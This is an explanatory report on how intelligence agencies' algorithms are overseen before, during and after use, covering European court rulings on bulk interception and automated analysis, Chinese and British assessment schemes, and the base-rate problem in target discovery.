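# Oversight of algorithms in intelligence analysis before, during and after their use

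## Algorithms in intelligence analysis and the three stages of oversight

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgments on which a government can act. In *AI and expertise*, an article published by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting or see an enemy's missiles up close, so they delegate both the observing and the interpreting to an intelligence service. Analysts piece together information from recruited sources, satellites and intercepted messages, judge how far to trust each fragment, and write an assessment for a minister or a general.

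Intelligence agencies began using algorithms because digital collection brings in far more than people can read. Much of this material is held in bulk datasets, large collections of records that mostly concern people of no intelligence interest. The simplest use is triage, in which software ranks incoming messages, images or reports and people read from the top. Nobody reads the lowest-ranked items, so a poor ranking can hide something for good. Translation is another routine use, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists it among the CIA's recent projects. Algorithms also link records, which is harder. Zhang and Ma (2023), in *Algorithmic Risks and Their Regulation in Intelligent Intelligence Analysis*, describe the use of knowledge graphs, which are databases of people, places and events and the relations between them. Software can use such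 a graph to infer a connection that appears in no single record.

Target discovery means searching data for people whose behaviour fits a pattern of interest but who are not yet known to the agency. Murray, Fussey and colleagues say in *Effective Oversight of Large-Scale Surveillance Activities* (2021) that states use large-scale surveillance to find such people, uncover networks and build detailed profiles. Prediction compares present data with past cases to project how a situation will develop. In drafting, the newest use, a language model does part of the writing.

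Target discovery needs closer oversight than translation because, when targets are rare, even a tool that seems excellent produces mostly wrong alerts (an alert is a single result that an algorithm flags for human attention). In an invented example, a bulk dataset covers ten million people, of whom the agency wants to find 100. An algorithm that catches 99 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everybody else produces 99 correct alerts and about 100,000 wrong ones. Fewer than one alert in a thousand points to a real target.

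### Where practice stands in 2026

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had for the first time used AI to generate an intelligence report. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) gives the fullest account of his speech. Ellis said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. He said AI "coworkers" in the analysts' software would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards and flag trends. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

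It is unclear how much of the report the AI produced on its own. Defense One reports only that the CIA used AI to generate the document. OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*, which excerpts a Politico story, calls the report "autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes furthest, saying no human was involved. All of these accounts rest on one speech. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard the speech, calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the CIA's human-spying branch. If so, the AI may have written up information from the field, which is much less than a finished assessment, but no other account confirms this detail. None of the accounts gives the report's subject, the data behind it, or whether an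 officer checked it before it went out, all of which an inspector would want to know. The announcement is almost no evidence of how well such tools perform, though it gives some indication of what the agency means to do.

The CIA also wants to adopt technology faster. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), the text of a speech of 30 June, John Ratcliffe said that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. The goal is now six months for most purchases, and the agency had made nearly 400 purchases in half a year. He promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", and said that people would still choose the direction. This is a defensible way to adopt software, but a shorter approval leaves more faults to find later, so more of the burden falls on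 whoever monitors the tools once they are running.

### What each stage can catch

Review before use, which lawyers call ex ante review, is any assessment, test or approval that an agency must complete before it uses an algorithm or gives it new data. A reviewer can stop a tool that has no legal basis or that was trained on data the agency had no right to hold. She can also do the arithmetic above before the software has flagged anyone. But she cannot observe how analysts will use the tool. She does not know which selectors (search terms, such as phone numbers, that pick items out of a large body of data) they will add next year, or whether they will approve alerts without proper checks when they are tired. She also cannot observe drift, the change in an algorithm's accuracy as the data or the world changes.

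Supervision during use means checking an algorithm while it runs, with the possibility of correcting or stopping it. Its main instrument is the audit log, an automatic record of who ran which query or model, on what data, when and with what result. In the log, an inspector can notice a rising share of wrong alerts, or an analyst who has never rejected an alert. Murray and colleagues point out that changing selectors during an operation can bring a significant number of new people into view, and they conclude that continuous control is a full-time job for a body with its own technical staff. Even then, an inspector usually works from samples. The log will probably not show that an alert led another ministry to refuse a visa eight months later.

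Review after the event, or ex post review, covers inspections, investigations, complaints and court cases about what an algorithm and its users have already done. It is the only stage at which anyone can examine the consequences and a wronged person can obtain a remedy. But people are unlikely to complain about surveillance they do not know about, and agencies do not tell them about it while it lasts. By the time somebody finds an error, the algorithm's result may have fed into other decisions that a court cannot easily trace or reverse.

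The agency's own staff are responsible for some of these checks, and an oversight body is responsible for others. An oversight body is an institution outside the agency's chain of command, such as a commission, inspector, court or parliamentary committee.

Murray and colleagues divide the process into nearly the same stages: authorisation, ongoing supervision, and review after the fact. Authorisation is a formal decision that permits an agency to collect, keep or analyse data for a stated purpose and period. It is narrower than review before use, because a judge can properly authorise an operation even if no one has tested the software that will sift the results.

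Murray and colleagues mainly object to the idea that a strong stage of oversight can make up for a weak one. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a version of this idea in 2018 in a Swedish case, *Centrum för Rättvisa*. It held that prior approval by a judge was an important safeguard but not an absolute requirement, because extensive judicial oversight afterwards might counterbalance its absence. The Court's Grand Chamber revisited the case in 2021 and asked for "end-to-end" safeguards. Murray and colleagues argue that the 2018 reasoning treats surveillance as a private injury that can be compensated later. Surveillance also has a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activities because they fear being watched. This effect begins as soon as the surveillance does, so a tribunal cannot undo it years later.

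The chilling effect is a reasonable concern, but it supports less than they want. People are chilled only if they suspect an algorithm is in use, and rigorous approval reassures them only if they hear of it. The argument therefore favours strict, published rules more than strict approval itself. Their other argument is that information from surveillance spreads into later decisions about many people, and a remedy cannot follow it everywhere. This argument holds up better for algorithms.

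Murray and colleagues also ask whether one institution should both approve operations and inspect them. The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office does both, and critics at their workshops complained that it was marking its own homework. British oversight officials answered that their judges see every application instead of a sample, and that what inspectors learn on site helps judges ask better questions about the next application. Murray and colleagues would accept a single body with a firewall between the two functions, though they leave open whether the public would trust it. The officials have a point about software, because someone who has seen a model go wrong is much better placed to question the request for its successor.

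### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

"Before use" hides two different questions, and an economic model helps to separate them. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, imagine a regulator facing a firm, such as a lender, whose aims differ from its own. The firm trains an algorithm on data τ and obtains a policy f, a function that turns an applicant's features x into a decision f(x). It then deploys the policy in a world whose state θ nobody fully knew at training time. A regulator can write rules for three points on this line:

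- An ex-ante rule applies before training and restricts what the firm may do with the data, for instance by excluding a protected characteristic. In the model the policy may then depend only on ψ(τ), the data after that exclusion.
- An ex-interim rule applies to the finished policy before deployment. The policy must belong to a permitted set, which can itself depend on the training data. A stress test of a lending model works this way.
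- An ex-post rule applies to outcomes in the real world, such as the gap in lending rates between two groups.

The regulator also chooses when to check compliance, and the check can come after the stage at which the rule applies. For example, a ban on using ethnic origin as an input constrains the agency before training, but an inspector might look for a breach only after a complaint, three years into use. Such a ban is written as prior control but works in practice as review after the event, so it is worth asking which of the two a surveillance statute provides.

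Gillis and colleagues favour the ex-interim rule. Input bans are rigid because they ignore what the model learned. Outcome rules are blunt because they penalise bad luck as well as bad design. A lender's defaults, for example, depend on the economy as well as on its model. A finished model can be tested before it harms anyone, but human discretion cannot be tested in the same way because nobody can write down in full how an official will decide. The drawback is that an ex-interim check may require the training data and a good deal of engineering, whereas outcomes are often easy to count.

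Gillis and colleagues write about firms, whose outcomes are easier to observe than an intelligence agency's. A banking regulator can count loans and defaults, but an intelligence inspector cannot count the plots that a model missed, and a person it wrongly flagged may never find out. This makes the case for testing the finished model stronger for agencies than for banks. Their scheme also treats deployment as a single step, so it has no separate stage for supervision during use, although that stage may be the longest for an agency's tool. Agencies retrain their tools, add data and change thresholds, and each change produces a new policy that the last test did not cover.

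### Zhang and Ma's three-stage scheme

Zhang Tao and Ma Haiqun, who write from library and information science at Heilongjiang University in China, propose applying the three stages to intelligence analysis as a whole. Their Chinese term for intelligence, *qingbao*, covers business and financial research as well as secret services, which explains much of their choice of examples. The English version of their proposal is a machine translation, so its terms are approximate.

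They begin with three risks: opacity, defects and manipulation. Opacity, or the black box problem, means that users can see an algorithm's inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. This is partly because even analysts cannot explain a deep neural network, and partly because developers hide their methods to keep competitors from copying them. Defects are biases and gaps in the algorithm. Some arise because programmers use historical data without noticing its flaws, and others because designers build in their own prejudices. Manipulation occurs when people manipulate an algorithm for their own purposes or when an algorithm influences the people who rely on it.

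In the most original part of their paper, Zhang and Ma describe an "intelligence cocoon". A recommendation system learns what an analyst tends to read and supplies more of it. Her sources narrow from many to one, her habits train the system further, and her preconceptions harden until neither she nor the decision-maker she serves notices what is missing. Zhang and Ma did not measure this among real analysts, so it remains a plausible hypothesis. It matters for oversight because every recommendation in a cocoon can be accurate and relevant, so the system would pass a test before use. Only someone who follows what analysts see over months could detect the narrowing.

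The scheme itself assigns tasks to each stage.

**Before use**, agencies would sort algorithms by field (finance, military, security, counter-terrorism, emergencies), because each field needs a different assessment. They would also grade them by security level, according to their complexity and the social harm they could do. A standard library would then match each combination of field and level to the most suitable algorithm, and replace needlessly complex methods with ones people can understand. The next step would be common assessment norms, which Zhang and Ma model on a 2018 Chinese specification for assessing deep learning that covers requirements, design, implementation and operation. They say China's intelligence field has no assessment system of this kind.

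**During use**, the departments that administer intelligence work would keep an inventory of automated analysis systems, and every system on it would be assessed in advance and monitored continuously. Regulators would have the power to investigate and obtain information. Academic and non-profit organisations that understand intelligence would add outside supervision, partly through research committees on algorithms. Developers and users would file their algorithms, or at least the underlying logic, with a regulator or industry body, and supervision would be stricter where the potential harm is greater.

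**After an algorithm is used**, responsibility would be divided into tiers, with a standard for each kind of risk, so that nobody could blame an analytical error on the algorithm. Audits would supply the evidence. The state would consider a general Algorithm Law, and intelligence agencies would write their own review specifications and responsibility frameworks.

Much of this is sensible. The inventory may be the most useful part, since nobody can supervise a system they don't know exists, and the grading means scarce inspectors don't spend time on harmless translation tools. Filing is weaker, because a regulator can learn little about what a neural network does with live data from a description of its logic.

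The scheme is stronger than the argument for it. Zhang and Ma treat opacity as the root of the other risks, arguing that black boxes lead to defects, then to information cocoons, and then to manipulation. But their own account of hidden prejudice in historical data implies that even a simple rule can be biased if it rests on biased records, and transparency would not remove that bias.

None of the cases Zhang and Ma cite comes from an intelligence agency. They illustrate opacity with automated investment advice. For defects, they use recruitment software, recommendation systems and *Loomis*, a Wisconsin case in which a judge sentenced a man with the help of COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending. (They suggest that programmers gave COMPAS race as an input, but its questionnaire did not ask for it.) For manipulation, they use Cambridge Analytica, the political advertising firm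 that profiled voters, and treat its influence on results as settled although it remains in dispute. These cases do show that such failures occur. But Loomis knew about his score and could challenge it in open court, and a public outcry helped to close Cambridge Analytica. Accountability depended on exposure in both cases, and secrecy prevents that exposure, so the stage Zhang and Ma rely on for responsibility loses what made it work.

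They do not say what would replace it. The bodies they name are administrative departments, committees within the intelligence field, friendly academics and unspecified regulators. They give no court, parliament or complainant a role in judging an agency, and they do not say who could order an unwilling agency to switch a system off. They know that most of these algorithms are confidential and warn that transparency could leak intelligence, but in response they propose only filing and graded supervision. A well-meaning agency could use the scheme as a guide to good management, but it would do little to restrain an agency that was not well-meaning.

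### Why general AI law mostly stops short

Zhang and Ma hope for a general Algorithm Law, but most of the broad AI rules passed so far do not cover national security. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates by degree of risk. Horsley (2024), in *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation*, explains that high-risk systems, which include many tools for law enforcement and justice, must be evaluated before use and during their life-cycle. Such evaluation would provide much of what oversight of intelligence algorithms needs. However, Horsley, then New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, adds that the Act exempts tools for military and national security purposes.

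That exemption, in Article 2(3), covers systems that serve *exclusively* military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a police force takes over a spy agency's link-analysis tool to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use and can require the tool to be evaluated, even though the Act did not require this when the agency used it solely for national security.

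The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that includes the European Court of Human Rights, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Under Article 3(2), states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. In the United States, the White House budget office instructed federal agencies on how to govern their AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence activities.

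Governments have two reasons for these exemptions. EU states kept national security outside the Union's control long before anyone drafted an AI law, and a public register of high-risk systems would show adversaries what to evade. Neither reason explains why an agency should be exempt from a confidential test by a cleared inspector. Voluntary guidance fills part of the gap. Horsley describes a 2020 US intelligence framework under which officials should document a tool's purpose and limits, decide how a human will be involved, and review it periodically, but officials who ignore such guidance break no law. The binding limits on intelligence algorithms come mostly from surveillance statutes and human rights law, much of which legislators and judges wrote with the interception of messages in mind.

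## What European courts require at each stage

Staged oversight became a legal requirement in Europe through Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with that right only on a clear legal basis, and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as national security. The Convention binds Britain as well as the EU states and has no general exemption for intelligence agencies. On 25 May 2021 the Grand Chamber, the highest formation of the European Court of Human Rights, ruled on two systems of bulk interception, in which an agency copies large volumes of international traffic and then searches them. It found that both Britain's system, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, and Sweden's, in *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*, breached Article 8. At least five other states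 openly ran such systems at the time, including France, Germany and the Netherlands.

### Four steps of growing intrusion

The British government argued that the only meaningful interference with privacy occurs when someone selects a communication for examination. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed and described bulk interception as a gradual process with four steps:

1. The agency intercepts communications and their metadata (data about a communication, such as who contacted whom and when) and keeps them for an initial period.
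2. Software applies selectors to the retained material. A "strong" selector, such as an email address, points to one person, while a complex query combines several criteria.
3. Analysts examine what the software has picked out.
4. The agency keeps the results and uses them, for example in a report or by passing them to a foreign partner.

Article 8 applies at every stage, but the intrusion grows from one stage to the next. Intercepting messages and immediately discarding them is a slight interference. The need for safeguards is greatest at the end, when information about a particular person is analysed or an analyst reads that person's messages. The Court did not accept that metadata is necessarily less sensitive than content, because bulk metadata can reveal a person's contacts, movements and browsing habits.

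A single check at the beginning is not enough if intrusion grows along the way, so the Court required "end-to-end safeguards". The agency must assess necessity and proportionality at each step, a body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the outset, and the operation must be open to supervision and to independent review afterwards. The authorising body need not be a court. It must know the purpose of the operation and which bearers (the cables or channels that carry the traffic) the agency is likely to tap.

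The hardest point was how to approve selectors. Britain told the European Court of Human Rights that its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, used many thousands of them and had to change some rapidly during an investigation. It argued that requiring a judge to approve each one in advance would therefore damage the agency's ability to find threats. The Court largely accepted this, so the authorisation has to identify only the types or categories of selectors. For a strong selector linked to an identifiable person, the agency must record a justification, and someone else in the agency must check it before the search.

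The agency must keep detailed records at each step so that supervisors can follow the process. Afterwards, anyone who suspects that their communications were intercepted must have access to an independent body that gives reasons for its decisions and can order the agency to stop intercepting or to destroy the material. If such a body exists, the agency does not have to tell people that it intercepted their communications.

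To judge a whole system, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether national law clearly defines eight things:

1. the grounds on which interception may be authorised;
2. the circumstances in which a person's communications may be intercepted;
3. the procedure for authorisation;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for passing it to others;
6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and the rules for deletion;
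7. supervision by an independent authority, with powers to deal with breaches;
8. independent review after the event, again with powers to deal with breaches.

The last two criteria matter most for the three stages because they make interception lawful only if it is subject to supervision and later review. But none of the eight criteria addresses accuracy. An agency could satisfy them all while using a search method that flags mostly the wrong people. A proportionality assessment might include the error rate, though the Court set no standard for it.

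### A weak start in Britain and a weak end in Sweden

The Court found three fundamental defects in the British system, all of which arose before the search. Two were failures of review before use. A government minister issued the warrants, so no independent body approved the operation at the outset. Warrant applications did not name the categories of selectors, so even the minister could not assess them. The third defect arose while an operation was running, because analysts could add a selector linked to a named person without prior approval from anyone else in the agency. They had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu and explain it in free text, and inspectors could audit the record later.

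The European Court of Human Rights considered the certificate meant to limit what analysts could read too vague to restrict anything, because it described the permitted material in broad categories such as intelligence on terrorism.

Britain's later stages, by contrast, came out well. The Interception of Communications Commissioner, a former senior judge who supervised the system, had inspected 970 warrants in 2016, equal to 61 per cent of those in force at the end of that year. His inspectors read analysts' justifications and interviewed staff. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal heard complaints from anyone who suspected interception, could demand secret documents and could quash a warrant. The Court called this a robust remedy and still held that good supervision and a good tribunal could not make up for the weak start. (The case concerned a law of 2000. Under its successor, a judge must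 approve a minister's decision to issue a bulk warrant.)

Sweden had roughly the opposite problem. A special court approved each mission of the signals intelligence agency, the FRA, with a privacy representative present to argue for the public. The Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate then supervised the work and carried out 102 inspections in eight years. The European Court of Human Rights found that these two bodies worked well as a safeguard before and during interception. The three shortcomings came later:

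- No clear rule required the agency to destroy intercepted material that contained no personal data. This belongs to the handling of data during and after an operation, and the Court thought its effect limited.
- Nothing in the law required officials to consider individuals' privacy before sending intelligence to a foreign partner. This lies in the fourth step, the use of results, and the Court considered it potentially very serious.
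- Review after the event was ineffective. The Inspectorate investigated complaints about operations that it had itself supervised, and it told complainants only that it had carried out an investigation.

The last of these gives legal weight to critics' concern that the British commissioner's office might review its own decisions. However, the conflict in the Swedish case was between supervising and handling complaints, and the Court did not rule that one body may never both approve and inspect.

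Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, who agreed with the result but wanted much stricter rules, noted in his separate opinion that the Inspectorate had investigated 132 complaints and never found for the complainant. He blamed its double role. He may be right, but the figure proves little by itself, because most people who suspect interception are probably mistaken. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the complaints were unfounded or the Inspectorate was too lenient.

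The two judgments partly match the position Murray and colleagues took before the Grand Chamber ruled, that strong safeguards at one stage should not excuse weak ones at another. The Court ruled against Britain despite its strong supervision and review, and against Sweden despite its strong approval and supervision. But it still assesses each system as a whole, and it tolerated Britain's broad grounds for interception because other safeguards could compensate for them. A state therefore needs adequate safeguards at every stage, but above that minimum, stronger safeguards in one area can make up for weaker ones in another.

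Critics thought the minimum was too low. Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021), a commentary on the Swedish case, sides with those who saw the judgments as normalising mass surveillance. The criticism has some merit, since the Court accepted bulk interception as vital and ruled only on how states run it. But the judgments also turned good practice into conditions that a court can enforce.

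### The EU Court of Justice on automated analysis

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with software mainly as a means of applying selectors. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law, has been more specific about automated analysis itself. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it considered a French law that required telecommunications companies to run automated analysis on their customers' metadata to detect possible terrorist threats. The Court treated this as a particularly serious interference because it covers everyone who uses the network, including people with no connection to terrorism.

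It allowed such analysis only while a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, and only for as long as is strictly necessary. It then set conditions that fall at different stages:

- The models and criteria, fixed in advance, must be specific and reliable enough to identify people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism. They must not discriminate, and they may not rest on sensitive characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion alone.
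- A court or an independent administrative body must be able to review the decision to authorise the analysis, and its ruling must bind the agency.
- Because automated analysis always makes some errors, a person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities take any measure against the individual, including closer surveillance.
- The authorities must regularly re-examine the models, criteria and databases to make sure that they remain reliable and up to date.

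The last condition deals with drift, which the Strasbourg criteria do not mention. For automated analysis, the Court asked for "effective" review of the authorisation but did not say that this review must take place before the analysis starts. It expressly required prior review only for the next measure, collecting a suspect's metadata in real time. A state could therefore argue that a prompt, binding check after the software has started is enough, even though the software covers far more people than real-time collection does.

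*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned a 2016 EU directive under which airlines send passengers' booking data to a national unit. The unit compares the data with police databases. It also tests the data against "pre-determined criteria" to find people whom nobody yet suspects of terrorism or serious crime. Of the European judgments, this one is the closest to an intelligence analyst's work because it deals with target discovery in a bulk dataset.

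According to European Commission figures cited by the Court, officials found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated processing in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Those who write the criteria must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt, and keep the number of innocent people flagged to a minimum. Officials need clear rules for reviewing matches consistently, and must document what they do.

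A system that is wrong five times out of six can still be useful if officials review each alert properly, but innocent people then depend mainly on that review for protection. If targets are as rare as in the invented example of ten million people, officials would see almost nothing but errors and might well stop looking carefully. Requiring human review of every alert therefore protects people much less when nobody limits the number of alerts.

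The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, especially the criteria or their weights, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that criteria the software rewrites during use are not "pre-determined", as the directive requires them to be. It added that such systems can be opaque, so nobody may be able to explain why the program flagged a particular passenger, which would deprive her of an effective remedy in court.

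The ruling's implications for ordinary machine learning are less clear. A team might train a model on old data, freeze it and have officials test it before using it. The first objection does not seem to apply to such a model, because it does not alter its own criteria. The second may still apply if the model is a large neural network, because freezing a model does not make it explainable. The ruling is best read as forbidding unsupervised change and casting doubt on any model whose individual results nobody can explain.

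### The German judgment on police data

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went furthest in separating analysis from collection. Its judgment of 16 February 2023, *Automated data analysis*, concerns police forces and does not rule on intelligence agencies. The court examined laws of two German states, Hesse and Hamburg, that let police link separate databases and search them for connections between people, groups and objects. Hamburg had never used this power. Hesse had bought Gotham, a platform from the American software company Palantir, in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA. The platform drew on criminal case records, data from seized phones and metadata from telecommunications surveillance, among other sources. About 2,100 people had access, and police used it in around 14,000 cases a year.

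The Court held that automated analysis of stored data interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the police use, even if the police obtained all of it lawfully. The original collection can provide part of the justification. Police may generally reuse data for the same purpose, but they need a further justification to use it for another. Linking and searching data can do harm that collecting it did not, and this separate interference also needs to be justified.

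How strong that justification must be depends on which data go into the analysis and which methods the software may use. If the interference is serious, police may run the analysis only to protect particularly weighty interests, such as people's lives, and only when there is at least an identifiable danger to them. A legislature can permit analysis on weaker grounds if it restricts the data and the methods tightly enough. It must set the basic limits itself but can leave technical detail to the authorities, who must then document and publish their rules, partly so that data protection officers can check compliance.

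Both laws had allowed analysis as a precaution against future serious crime without requiring any such danger, and the Court found this part of each unconstitutional. Precautionary analysis accounted for about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 annual cases. The Court voided Hamburg's provision but let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023 under strict conditions. Police needed specific facts suggesting that a particularly serious crime had already been committed and that similar crimes endangering lives or the security of the state would follow. They had to explain each use in writing and could not include information from phone tapping, undercover officers or similarly intrusive sources.

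The Federal Constitutional Court did not decide whether the existing safeguards were adequate for self-learning systems. That part of the case was inadmissible because the complainants had not argued it in enough detail.

### Is analysis a separate intrusion?

The legal dispute is about whether an agency needs a new justification to run a new algorithm over data it has already obtained lawfully, such as travel records, intercepted metadata and a purchased list of phone subscribers.

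The argument for requiring authorisation to use an algorithm is that it can produce information that was in none of the records. A phone list and a set of flight bookings may each be harmless, but linking them can suggest that a particular person has been meeting an extremist. Whoever approved collecting them could not have considered that result, especially if the algorithm did not exist at the time. Murray and colleagues add that weak controls on access undo the safeguards on collection, so authorisation should cover both.

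Governments reply that the original authorisation already covers analysis, because agencies collect intelligence in order to analyse it. On this view, a further approval would add delay and little protection. Hesse's legislature said that its platform used only data that police had already obtained lawfully, within existing limits on what the data could be used for. It also said that valuable warnings had been missed because data was scattered across databases, and cited the murders committed by the neo-Nazi group NSU. Britain told the European Court of Human Rights that necessity and proportionality governed every stage, from obtaining material to deleting it.

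The governments have a good case against requiring outside approval of every query, but a much weaker one against requiring it for an algorithm. GCHQ could not ask a judge to approve thousands of changing selectors, but an agency that runs one model over ten million records can submit that model once, and again when it changes substantially. Britain argued in 2021 that the meaningful intrusion happens when a communication is selected for examination. If so, justifying collection is not enough, and the software that selects communications needs the closest justification.

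European law now leans towards requiring states to justify analysis separately, though courts differ in how far they support this. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that Article 8 applies again at each step and that automatic processing increases the need for safeguards. That principle is easy to apply to data an agency already holds, but the detailed rules are harder to apply. A purchased dataset has no bearers for an independent body to approve, and a model that scores everyone in it has no categories of selectors. The extra protection for strong selectors does not help either, because in target discovery the agency has no name to search for until the model produces one. An authorising body would need to examine the model's purpose, data and error rate instead. This would be a sensible adaptation of the Court's test, but the Court did not itself set out these requirements.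 The campaign group Access Now had argued in the case that machine learning made large datasets more invasive, but the Court's reasoning did not address this.

The European Court of Human Rights was also fairly lenient about searches of stored metadata. Britain kept metadata for up to several months to find threats it did not yet know about, which is much like target discovery. Analysts needed a minister's approval to search the content of messages for a person known to be in Britain, but not to search metadata for that person. The government said analysts might run many thousands of metadata queries a week. The Court accepted this difference in treatment, provided that the choice of selectors was properly controlled.

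The conditions set by the Court of Justice in Luxembourg fit algorithms much better, but they apply in fewer situations. EU law applied in *La Quadrature du Net* because France made private companies process the data. The Court said that when a state intercepts communications directly, without imposing duties on the companies, national law and the Convention apply instead of the directive on electronic privacy. The same will usually be true when an agency analyses data it already holds. *Ligue des droits humains* interprets a directive about terrorism and serious crime. The Court held that Belgium could not also use the passenger data for its intelligence services' general monitoring, so it did not need to say how such services should analyse the data. National judges and legislators may borrow the conditions on reliability and human re-examination, but EU law does not oblige them to do so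 for an agency's internal tools.

The German judgment gives the clearest answer to the question, but its strict threshold does not carry over directly to intelligence agencies. In an April 2022 ruling on Bavaria's domestic intelligence service, the same court said that intelligence agencies may begin surveillance on weaker grounds than police because they cannot arrest or search anyone. In exchange, it strictly limited what they may pass to the police. The idea that analysis is a separate interference should apply to both police and intelligence agencies, since it depends on what the software reveals, not on who runs it. The requirement of an identifiable danger probably does not apply to intelligence agencies. If it did, it would rule out much of target discovery, which begins before anyone has identified a danger.

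Some legislatures already treat interception separately from the retention and examination of data. According to the Court of Appeal's *R Liberty v Secretaries of State* (2023), Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 covers both interception and the retention and examination of bulk personal datasets.

Later rulings have extended these principles. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the human rights court held that interference with communications takes place where an agency intercepts, searches, examines and uses them, so people living abroad can bring a claim against Britain. France's Constitutional Council ruled on network-scanning algorithms in 2025. In February 2025 the Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, about a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation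 of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the company claims this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. The data protection law behind that ruling does not cover national security, but this review procedure would suit a secret algorithm at least as well as a commercial one.

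## Testing and risk assessment before an algorithm is used

European courts require reliable models and few wrong alerts, but they have not said how reliable a model must be or how an agency should measure its reliability. Agencies and their suppliers have to settle both questions, mostly in private, before a tool runs on live data. Two schemes for how they might do this come from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

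*Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) provides questions for judging how far an automated analysis intrudes on privacy. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) introduces a "system card", a form on which an agency and its supplier record the evidence that a purchased system works and is lawful. The US Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) gives staff a list of questions about many of the same issues.

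The British schemes draw heavily on interviews with officials, police, lawyers and industry, so they reflect what practitioners think an assessor needs, but they are not evidence that an assessor who follows them will identify a bad tool. Powell and Oswald use hypothetical case studies and recommend a trial on real systems as the first step.

### Stating the purpose and grading the risk

How accurate a tool needs to be depends on what it is for. The same link-analysis software may be good enough to suggest which file an analyst opens first but far too unreliable to put names on a watchlist. On Powell and Oswald's card, the agency states who will use the tool, how often and for what, and lists any uses it has ruled out as risky. It also explains why a method without an algorithm would be inadequate. If the agency later wants to use the tool for something else, it must at least revisit the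 card and may have to start a new one.

The next step is to decide how much scrutiny the tool needs. Zhang and Ma propose grading algorithms by complexity and social harm. Canada already does something similar in its civilian departments. Horsley notes that a federal directive requires them to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use any automated decision system. Officials answer a questionnaire, the score places the system at one of four levels, and higher levels carry stricter requirements. As first issued in 2019, the directive did not cover national security systems. In the United States, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) directed security agencies to identify prohibited and "high-impact" uses and to assess the risks of the high-impact ones before deployment.

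Janjeva and colleagues considered a numerical score for intrusion and decided against it. Interviewees with a legal background tended to raise the most concerns about such an approach, and one law enforcement representative feared that it would create false confidence, especially in the middle ground where someone has to consider the details. Critics of such scores also doubt that anyone can meaningfully compare a 30 per cent infringement of privacy with a 31 per cent one. The scheme instead has six groups of questions:

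- Datasets: how sensitive and detailed the data are, and whether less would do.
- Results: how accurate and explainable they are, who receives them, and whether they will trigger further collection.
- Human inspection: when a person first looks at the results, and whether there are enough people to do it.
- Tool design: which biases and assumptions the method contains, and how soon it will need retraining.
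- Data management: who has access, and when the agency deletes the data.
- Timelines and resources: how urgent the threat is, and whether the tool can deliver in time.

The answers are meant to give riskier proposals more internal scrutiny, not to produce a verdict. This is reasonable given the weakness of scores, but a project team could answer every question fully and change nothing. Setting a few triggers for this scrutiny in advance would help. For example, an agency could decide that any tool that ranks people who are not already suspects gets the top grade of scrutiny. This would cover target discovery, whatever its developers thought of the risk.

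A risk grade cannot make an unlawful tool lawful. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal criticised describing unlawful failures in data handling as "high legal risk", and held that such language could not excuse an actual breach.

### Where the training data came from

An assessor has to consider three sets of data: the records the tool will search, the training data, and the test data. Janjeva and colleagues ask about each separately, because any of them can contain sensitive or legally privileged material. They also ask whether the three match. A model trained on complete, carefully checked records may do badly on the patchy ones the agency holds, and its mistakes then lead to intrusion that serves no purpose. If anonymised or synthetic data would do for training, the agency has little reason to use real people's records.

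Permission to hold records does not always include permission to train a model on them. Under the US Intelligence Community framework, staff therefore identify the legal authority, agreement or contract behind every source of training, testing and operational data. They also check whether the law bars any later use of the tool from drawing on that data. The work is tedious, but problems are much easier to fix before training than afterwards, when removing one unlawful source may mean rebuilding the model.

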